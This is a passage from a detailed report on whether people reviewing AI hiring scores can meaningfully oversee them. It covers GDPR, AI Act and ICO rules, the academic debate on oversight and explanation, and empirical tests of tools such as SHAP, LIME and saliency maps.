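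Whether Article 22 applies then depends on whether the review is meaningful. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, adopted the European guidelines in 2017, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them in 2018. According to Rijo, the guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The Working Party also read the article as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody complains.

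Under this test, a reviewer's inability to interpret an output counts against them but is not decisive. It makes rubber-stamping more likely, because people find it hard to challenge a number they don't understand. But a recruiter who can't interpret a score is not rubber-stamping if they give every borderline applicant a work test and decide on the result.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a more detailed tool in July 2025. The AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents it as practical help, with examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the AP expects people who assess algorithmic results to know enough about AI and to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm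 didn't take into account. It also expects them to have a manageable workload, a clear interface and real authority to override the results.

A recruiter could satisfy all of this without knowing why the applicant got a 62. It would be much harder without knowing what the 62 stands for, because the recruiter could not sensibly weigh the number against an interview. Under the AP's approach, then, being unable to interpret the output in the narrow sense is nearly enough to fail the test, while lacking an explanation of the score only counts against passing.

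Whether reviewers can interpret an AI system's output may matter more in future. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' tool, cites Article 14 of the AI Act to help clarify human intervention under the GDPR. If regulators read the two laws together, a provider's failure to make its system's output interpretable could also become a problem for the employer under Article 22 of the GDPR.

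The AP has also applied its standard to the government. In its advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to pick out risky cases without a specific law, as long as they first examine the risk of discrimination and people then assess the cases with meaningful intervention. According to the policy response of the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, the AP was concerned that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the office could not yet demonstrate that it was. So the AP expects an organisation to produce evidence of its reviews, which is difficult if its staff can't give any reason for agreeing with the software.

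The EDPS wrote its checklist for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, has a heading on explainability, under which decisions should be "interpretable enough for users to evaluate". Three items belong to it:

- Users receive plain-language summaries of the system's logic, or the reasoning for each decision under review.
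- Clear evidence shows that every decision is traceable to its underlying grounds and justification.
- The system displays its outputs with confidence scores, which express how certain the model is.

A screening system built on a large language model could meet the first item with a general summary, because the "or" makes reasons for each decision optional. The second item is much harder to meet if "grounds" means whatever actually produced the score. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate, and it gives the recruiter a second number to interpret, as in a display that reads "62, confidence 90 percent".

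Missing an item on the checklist doesn't make a review unlawful, because the EDPS states that the checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal compliance test. An uninterpretable output is therefore a gap that an institution should try to close. The EDPS is stricter about systems that need frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and holds that an institution should not put one into use until it has dealt with the risks. If a recruiter keeps having to correct bad scores given to good applicants, the employer should, in the EDPS's view, fix the system, even if the recruiter corrects them well.

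### The British test

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In March 2026, the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on what this means. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, and take the relevant data into account. They should also be trained and qualified "to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks".

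This test comes closest of the four to making interpretation a condition. If "logic" means how the model gets from an application to a score of 62, no training could enable a recruiter to understand it, and no recruiter could be meaningfully involved. The ICO probably doesn't intend that, because it uses "should" for these criteria but "must" for the rule that a person has to get involved before the decision takes effect. It also tells organisations to consider how much they rely on profiling, because complex profiling makes it difficult for reviewers "to fully explain or challenge the outcome", which treats difficulty in explaining an output as a matter of degree. A recruiter who doesn't know what the score means would still very likely fail the test.

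Under the draft, reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision. If a recruiter carefully examines only one application in ten, the decisions on the other nine are solely automated.

In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This review is easy because the manager knows exactly what the flag means and can check it against the recorded times. It would be harder with a suitability score of 62, because the manager would not know exactly what the score means and would have no similar record to check it against.

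Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Since February 2026, Rijo explains, British organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer whose recruiters can't interpret a score could therefore admit that the system decides and let rejected applicants challenge the result. But the person who hears the challenge may be no better at interpreting the score of 62 than the first recruiter was.

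The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions may still change. *AdTech 3.0*, which the ICO published on 13 November 2026, still described the guidance as forthcoming.

Enforcement so far gives little guidance on borderline cases. In October 2026 the EDPB reported that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) had fined Uber almost €825 million under the GDPR, following complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer reviews were too low. Uber has appealed. Because the AP found that these decisions were fully automated, it did not need to decide how much a human reviewer would have had to understand.

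### Explaining a decision under Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply even if a recruiter carefully reviewed the application. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

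An employer can sometimes give this explanation even if its recruiter couldn't interpret the score. For example, the recruiter might notice the 62, set a work test, and reject the applicant for solving only two of the ten tasks. The employer owes the applicant an explanation of the decision, and it can give one by saying that the low score prompted the test and the test result led to the rejection.

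If the recruiter rejected the applicant because of the 62, the score is the main element of the decision. If the seller tested the system, the employer can add what happened to earlier applicants with similar scores. That explanation is clear, but it doesn't tell the applicant what in the application counted against them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the AP thinks an explanation under the GDPR should let people check whether the data are accurate and the processing lawful, and challenge the decision. If courts apply a similar standard to Article 86, the employer's explanation doesn't meet it. And if nobody at the company knows what the 62 stands for, the employer can't properly describe the system's role.

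Answering with only the score of 62 also carries a legal risk, because an employer that can give no other reason for a rejection has more or less admitted that its recruiter drew strongly on the score. The applicant can then argue, under the SCHUFA ruling, that the system made the decision and that Article 22 applies after all.

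## Arguments over whether oversight needs interpretation

Regulators mostly treat an uninterpretable score as weakening a human review, but not as making it worthless. Researchers disagree more openly. Some think a recruiter can rely on a well-tested system without learning why it produced a score of 62. Others think review without explanations tends to fail, and some critics think rules requiring oversight can do harm.

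### What an overseer has to know

Sterz and colleagues derive their four conditions for effective oversight from its main purpose, which they take to be reducing risk:

- Causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which an exhausted or very bored person may be unable to do.
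- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Opacity mainly reduces overseers' epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder oversight, and the two that concern understanding the system and its outputs affect only this condition. But training, subject expertise and a good selection of cases to review also improve epistemic access, and overseers need only enough knowledge to achieve their aims. A recruiter who knows that the system often underrates people who have changed careers may know enough to correct the error without knowing its cause.

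Opacity can also affect overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may hold back if they have no good explanation to give. A recruiter who can't say what is wrong with a score of 62 may find it easier to leave it unchanged.

How much knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about what the overseer has to detect. It defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task to an acceptable level. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a recruiter could meet all four earlier conditions and still not be effective.

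Their framework has three levels of ambition. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the most demanding level, the person and the system ideally do better together than either would alone. The recruiter's job involves at least error detection, which depends on whether errors are detectable, whether this recruiter can spot them, and whether the available interventions work.

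Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, such as outputs that break a rule of the field, outputs that disagree with a valid outside benchmark, and signs that the system is handling cases unlike those in its training. A recruiter can use cues like these without an explanation of any score. For example, if a fifth of applicants normally score below 50 but two thirds of one morning's applicants do, something has probably gone wrong. Explanations may also provide cues.

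### How good an overseer has to be

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite an applicant, and errs with probability p. The overseer reverses a share H of the wrong outputs and a share F of the right ones. Out of N outputs, pN are wrong, and the overseer corrects HpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are right, and the overseer spoils F(1 − p)N of them. The number of errors after the review is:

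N × [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F]

If all errors are equally costly, the review helps only if the overseer corrects more outputs than they spoil. That requires Hp > F(1 − p), or:

H/F > (1 − p)/p

In other words, most of the outputs that the overseer reverses must be wrong. The table applies this to 1,000 decisions.

| System and overseer | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
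|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, overseer reverses a random tenth | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| p = 0.1, H = 0.6, F = 0.05 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| p = 0.02, H = 0.6, F = 0.05 | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

Reversing outputs at random can nearly double the errors. An overseer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones is equally likely to reverse either, so they help only if the system is wrong more than half the time. An overseer who is 12 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one helps when the system is wrong 10% of the time, because the ratio only has to exceed 9. When the system is wrong 2% of the time, there are fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to reverse by mistake. The ratio then has to exceed 49, and the same overseer adds more errors than they correct.

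However, one kind of error is often worse than the other. Suppose the recruiter reviews only rejections, and 2 percent of them are wrong. In 1,000 rejections, the overseer from the table would save 12 good applicants by reversing wrong rejections and waste 49 interviews by reversing right ones. The review is worthwhile if losing a good applicant is more than about four times as bad as wasting an interview, and many employers would accept that it is.

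Sending the overseer only the doubtful cases also helps. Sterz and colleagues suggest a hiring tool that filters out the obviously fair evaluations. Suppose such a filter leaves 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and those 100 contain 12 of the system's 20 errors. The threshold for these cases is 88/12, or about 7, so the overseer from the table now helps, correcting about seven outputs and spoiling about four. The total falls from 20 errors to about 17.

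The calculation treats H and F as fixed, but people may check less carefully when a system is usually right. H and F are also hard to measure in hiring, since an employer rarely learns which rejections were mistakes. Still, the formula has no term for understanding the model. The overseer needs information that differs between right and wrong outputs, which could come from a work test or an explanation. An explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the score is right or wrong doesn't improve the ratio.

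### Relying on tested accuracy

The case for doing without explanations is based on accuracy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) contains the main versions of this case, which Buijsman then argues against. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theoretical understanding of why its treatments work, and that some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed if hospitals choose explainable systems over more accurate ones. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system, even if nobody can explain the dose.

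Durán and Jongsma use "reliability" to cover good test results, how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and whether its outputs are sensible evidence for the decision. In Buijsman's example, a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces could do well on a technical test and still fail this standard, because experts don't regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality. A seller defending the screening system on these grounds would have to justify the whole process behind the score.

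Krishnan (2020) makes a similar argument about discrimination, according to Buijsman. Auditors can find bias in the distribution of a system's outputs without explaining any of them. Such audits fit what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people monitor results over many cases and change the system if necessary. An analyst with a year of scores might find, for example, that the system marks down older people.

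These are good arguments for using an opaque system, but they are less useful to the person who has to oversee it. If the recruiter knows only that the system errs in 10 percent of cases, they have no reason to reverse one output rather than another. They should therefore accept every score, and the employer could drop the review.

Accuracy figures are more useful when they differ between kinds of cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers often override it there. If the seller's tests show that the system often misjudges people returning from a career break, the recruiter can examine those applications more closely. If the system rarely recommends a bad applicant but often rejects a good one, the recruiter can concentrate on rejections. Using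 the figures this way is interpretation in the narrow sense, and it needs no explanation of the model.

Buijsman objects that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decisions, because the person making them may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. An explanation could reduce both mistakes by making an output easier to check. Buijsman concedes that the explanations tried so far have done little to improve people's decisions, but argues that most of them also failed to make the systems understandable. People who saw the explanations became no better at predicting what the system would do, so Buijsman isn't calling the explanations bad merely because they failed to improve decisions.

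Buijsman's second objection is about correcting mistakes after the decision. An applicant may agree that there is a two-year gap in their CV but dispute that it should count against them, which they can't do if nobody knows that the gap mattered. Developers also find it harder to repair a fault whose cause they don't know, although they can sometimes guess the cause from the pattern of errors. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. That mistake is easy to diagnose because the two have a similar colour and shape, but many others are subtler.

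Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. The remaining objections are about how institutions should treat people.

Buijsman proposes separating the system's output from the final decision. For example, a health insurer can let software approve claims that score highly and have an employee assess the rest without AI assistance. The employee can then explain any refusal, since the software played no part in the reasoning. An employer could similarly invite high-scoring applicants automatically and hide the other applicants' scores from the recruiter. The recruiter might still guess that the remaining applicants had missed the cut-off. In Buijsman's example, the insurer tells employees that the remaining claims are complicated and need human attention, which may make them less likely to infer a low score. Someone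 would also have to oversee the automatic invitations.

### A higher standard for machines than for people

People are also opaque, since they are often wrong about their motives and make up reasons afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics of opaque systems overestimate how well people can account for their own decisions. The paper quotes a researcher who says a well-dressed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The credit checker would presumably give a different reason.

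When officials justify a decision, they give the considerations for and against it and are not expected to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to take the same form. They prefer explanations in terms of something like beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", to descriptions of a system's internal workings. They support a legal right to an explanation but worry that lawmakers will demand the wrong kind.

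Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double standard argument to reject it. Its premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, the call for more transparency is mistaken. This version is easier to attack than the original by Zerilli and colleagues, since they themselves want more transparency in algorithmic systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard directly and identify two kinds of situation that call for higher standards.

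There are practical reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. A manager who supervises a recruiter can't see inside the recruiter's head, but knows from experience that people get tired or favour applicants who resemble them. The manager has no comparable experience of how a language model goes wrong. A biased system can also affect applicants at every company that uses it, while a biased recruiter affects only the applicants he or she sees.

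Zerilli and colleagues wrote before language models could produce reasons on demand. The paragraph of reasons under the 62 takes the form they recommend, though it may be no more accurate than the credit checker's reasons for refusing a loan. The comparison with people is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only machines have this defect, but it doesn't help the recruiter decide whether to trust the 62.

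### Explanations as a means of checking

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether that is right. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can check within seconds whether it crosses a wall. They need to solve the maze themselves only if it does, since another path may still work.

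Whether an explanation helps depends on the details of the task. Suppose a person must find which of three exits has the shortest route, and the system draws a path to the one it recommends. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because the person still has to find the other two routes. If the system drew the shortest path to each exit, the person could compare them.

A system whose answers people can check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels pictures correctly 80 percent of the time, with help from a system that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the person can always tell from the system's explanations whether it is right, they can accept its correct answers and label the other pictures alone. They would then label 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the pictures correctly.

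Most explanations of predictions are less useful, because they describe which features influenced the system. They can fail to reveal an error when the system is wrong for a plausible reason, or lead a person to reject a correct answer when the system is right for a bad reason. Sometimes a bad reason is a useful warning, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such obvious cases are rare.

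Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the system's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, so the table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

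On this view, an explanation does not have to be faithful, meaning true to what actually produced the output. If the system's reasons include a false claim that the applicant has no driving licence, catching the error is useful even if it did not affect the score. Faithfulness matters more for repairing or auditing the system, but Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions.

Fok and Weld's argument is discouraging for hiring. A recruiter can easily check whether an applicant holds a licence, but "not recommended" is partly a prediction about how the applicant will perform, and the application doesn't settle that. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. A bank employee could not have known from any explanation which borrower would default. A work test gives the recruiter more information, but some uncertainty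 about the applicant's performance remains however well anyone understands the model.

### How oversight rules can do harm

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies create false confidence in that oversight, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. Agencies and vendors can then avoid answering for the harm by pointing to the human reviewer.

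One of Green's cases is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, that freedom protects defendants much less than it seems to. The concern is still current. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government.

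Better interpretation wouldn't fully answer Green's argument that even effective oversight can legitimise an unjust system. Suppose the screening system predicts which applicants the company's past recruiters would have invited, and those recruiters discriminated. An overseer who corrected every wrong prediction would reproduce the discrimination more exactly. In the calculation above, H would be 1 and F would be 0, but the company would still be treating applicants unfairly.

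Madeleine Clare Elish's objection is that people who work with automated systems can be blamed for failures they had little control over, while the systems' makers escape blame. Elish's 2019 paper calls these people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the company rejects an excellent applicant because of a bad score, it can say that the recruiter had every opportunity to override the score. Gaube and colleagues list this kind of scapegoating among the unsolved problems of oversight.

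The account by Sterz and colleagues supports Elish here. They hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. A recruiter who has a working override but no way of knowing that the 62 was wrong lacks epistemic access, so blaming them is a mistake. The employer may have had the test results and the power to change the process, in which case it is responsible.

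Green proposes institutional oversight in place of the current reliance on individual reviewers. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the justification had passed a democratic process of public review and approval.

A private employer has no obvious equivalent of the democratic stage, but it could adopt the requirement for evidence. Before using the screening system, it could give recruiters past applications whose outcomes it knows and measure how often they reverse wrong scores and how often they reverse right ones. The results would be imperfect, since the company only knows the outcomes for people it hired, but they would be better evidence that oversight works than a job description that says the recruiter is in charge.

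### Reasons for oversight other than catching errors

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before working out what would make it effective. They point to studies in which people did catch automated systems' errors. Green also accepts that it is an open research question whether better forms of oversight could work.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes other than reducing errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that it also keeps someone accountable and brings empathy into decisions. Their example of empathy is a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student looks after younger siblings, and extends a deadline. A recruiter who asks an applicant about a two-year gap in their CV does something similar. The recruiter needs time, access to the applicant and the authority to act on the answer, but does not need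 to understand how the model works.

Some philosophers connect oversight and explanation with dignity. Buijsman cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who argue that a fair procedure must let people speak on their own behalf, even if this isn't needed to reach the right result. Buijsman also cites Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanations on people's ability to pursue their own interests and hold others to account. A perfectly accurate system could violate both principles. Vredenburgh's principle requires that the applicant learn the reasons for the decision. The recruiter can give those reasons without explaining the score of 62, unless the score determined the decision.

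Oversight is harder to defend as a source of accountability. Corrêa and colleagues note that an AI system can't be liable, so assigning a person to oversee it makes holding someone answerable easier. This is close to what Elish warns about. Naming a responsible person is fair only if they could have prevented the harm, and an overseer who lacks the information to tell good outputs from bad ones usually couldn't. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves the purposes they describe, in part because it gives too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight, which leaves much of the burden on the individual overseer.

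## Tests of explanation tools for predictive models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the best-known explanation tools worked on models that turn a table of facts or an image into a score or label. The drafters probably had these tools in mind when they wrote of "interpretation tools and methods". Finding out whether such tools help people make better decisions requires experiments with people, but researchers can test whether a tool describes a model correctly without involving users. Many of the results of these tests are discouraging.

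### What the tools compute

Suppose a screening model scores job applicants using a table of data such as years of experience, length of career gap and number of past jobs. *LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates how the model behaves for applicants similar to a given one. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The recruiter sees the weights, such as +7 for each year of experience. The weights depend on how much the copies differ from the real applicant, which is set by whoever configures the tool.

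A *counterfactual explanation*, such as the statement that the system would have recommended this applicant if the gap had been six months, ideally reports the smallest change that would alter the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that in practice the software searches for a close case and can't guarantee that it has found the closest. There are usually many counterfactuals for each decision. Bordt and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 for each person in a standard set of German credit data, which records 20 facts about each loan applicant.

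*Heat maps* colour the parts of an image that influenced the result. A doctor might see a red patch over part of a lung, for example. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation on a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map.

*SHAP* divides the credit for a model's score among the features, which are the separate facts the model receives. It uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

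### A worked SHAP example

Suppose a simple model scores applicants using only their experience and career gaps, and gives one applicant 56 points. To find the effect of experience alone, the software keeps this applicant's experience, substitutes other applicants' career gaps one at a time, and averages the scores. To find the effect of the career gap, it keeps the gap and substitutes other applicants' experience in the same way.

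| What the software keeps from this applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Experience | 70 |
| Career gap | 40 |
| Both | 56 |

Adding experience first raises the score by 20 points, from 50 to 70. Adding it after the gap raises the score by 16, from 40 to 56. SHAP averages the two changes, so experience contributes +18. The gap lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and by 14 if it is added second, so it contributes −12. The two contributions add up to 6, the difference between this applicant's score of 56 and the average score of 50.

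With more features, the calculation covers every order in which the software could add them. For a model with d features, the contribution of feature j is:

sum over all sets J of the other features: [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

Here |J| is the number of features in the set J, and v(J) is the average score when the software keeps only those features from the applicant. With two features, both weights are one half.

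These contributions describe the score, not the applicant, so they would still be +18 and −12 even if 56 were far too low for the applicant's ability.

They also don't show what the applicant would score without the gap. The 70 in the table is an average over people with and without gaps. If half of the comparison group has a gap like this one, the applicant would score 84 without it, because 84 and 56 average to 70. If only a tenth of the group has such a gap, the applicant would score about 72 without it. Removing the gap would add 28 points in the first case and about 16 in the second, but the SHAP value is −12 in both.

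Even the sign of a contribution can depend on the comparison group. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example where the score is the first feature minus the square of the second, and a person's second feature is 4. The contribution of the second feature is −3 if other people's values range evenly from 2 to 5, but +12 if they range evenly from 2 to 8, even though raising it would lower this person's score in both cases.

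SHAP gives clear results for simple scorecards, though a recruiter who has the scorecard hardly needs it. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If a scorecard awards 8 points per year of experience and the average applicant has three years, an applicant with four years gets +8 for experience.

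### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look convincing and still reflect nothing the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces a network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, the heat maps should change a great deal if they depend on what the model learned.

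Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Two variants, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the first test because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after several blocks of layers were randomized, though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone judging the map by eye could have accepted it as an explanation of a model that no longer worked.

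*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these findings by showing that the results depend on the images and the task. On purpose-built images, where one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. The paper keeps the test's basic idea, and researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to heat maps from a newer kind of image model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, however, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

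Explanations of models trained on tabular data can have the same weakness. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, where it reached 96 percent accuracy, and another on the same data with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

### When two tools disagree

A cautious recruiter might run several explanation tools and trust them when they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

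Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One of their models was a neural network that predicts from seven facts whether a defendant counts as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were defendants for whom the two methods ranked the facts by importance in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for a simpler statistical model. On photographs divided into regions, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions almost identically.

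The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same score and both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to the fact that the methods compute different quantities. LIME describes how the model scores similar applicants, while SHAP compares the applicant with a population. The paper concludes that no such method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This is a good defence of the tools when researchers use them, but it helps a recruiter only if someone explains what "career gap: −12" compares the applicant with. A provider could do this in the instructions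 for use.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also proposes training the model so that the tools agree more often. That may reduce users' confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness when developers have trained the model to produce it.

Recent tests suggest that recruiters should trust the ranking of features more than the size of each feature's contribution. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced people's exact ages with age bands. In 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the setup, the contribution SHAP assigned to age shifted a lot even though the predicted class did not change. The ranking of the features barely changed, though, and the top three typically stayed the same. When Patel repeated the same calculation, LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

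Rankings of features by importance become unstable when two features carry much the same information, as age and years of experience do. Two equally accurate models can then rely on different features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be true to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and they propose averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The result concerns a feature's importance across the whole model, so it doesn't directly show that the explanation for one applicant is wrong. But an employer that audits the system for age discrimination could get a different answer after each retraining.

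### What a contribution cannot settle

Suppose the recruiter wants to know whether a longer career gap would lower the applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP's contributions alone cannot settle this for a complex model. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The method is *complete*: the contributions add up to the difference between this score and the average, as +18 and −12 add up to 6.
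- The method is *linear*: if the model merely adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own effect.
- The model comes from a rich enough class, one that includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Reasonably large neural networks qualify.
- The comparison group includes cases outside the range that the question is about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two. Under these assumptions, one model can lower the score for a longer gap and another can raise it, while both give the gap a contribution of −12. The proof works because a contribution also depends on how the model scores people very unlike the applicant. One can change those scores until the contribution is −12 without changing the scores of people similar to the applicant.

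The recruiter therefore has no dependable rule for reading the contribution. If a rule is guaranteed to give the right answer at least 80 percent of the time when a longer gap lowers the score, it can't be guaranteed to do so more than 20 percent of the time when a longer gap raises it. Someone who ignored the explanation and guessed "lowers" 80 percent of the time would do equally well.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this using neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets,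 but not on images.

The theorem has exceptions. All the methods the researchers tested describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Günther and colleagues, in a November 2026 version of their paper, reach a similar conclusion by a different route and extend it to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it rules out ways the model might behave on other cases that the prediction alone leaves open. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can use a series of yes-or-no questions of any length. It becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited and the recipient knows the limit. A counterfactual is uninformative about complex models unless it is the closest possible one. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

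Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard, since an explanation must rule out some behaviour with certainty. A recruiter with good reason to think the model is fairly smooth may still learn something from a contribution of −12. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can give developers useful hints when looking for faults, and they leave probable conclusions to future work. They also suggest that providers could accompany each explanation with evidence of how simple or stable the model is.

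Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. The recruiter can learn what the applicant would score without the gap by removing it and running the system once more. Broader questions require more runs. They calculate that finding out whether a fairly smooth model reacts to small changes in ten pixels can take about 20,000 runs.

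### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most accurate explanation they can get. A bank that has refused someone a loan has different interests, because the customer may use the explanation to contest the refusal.

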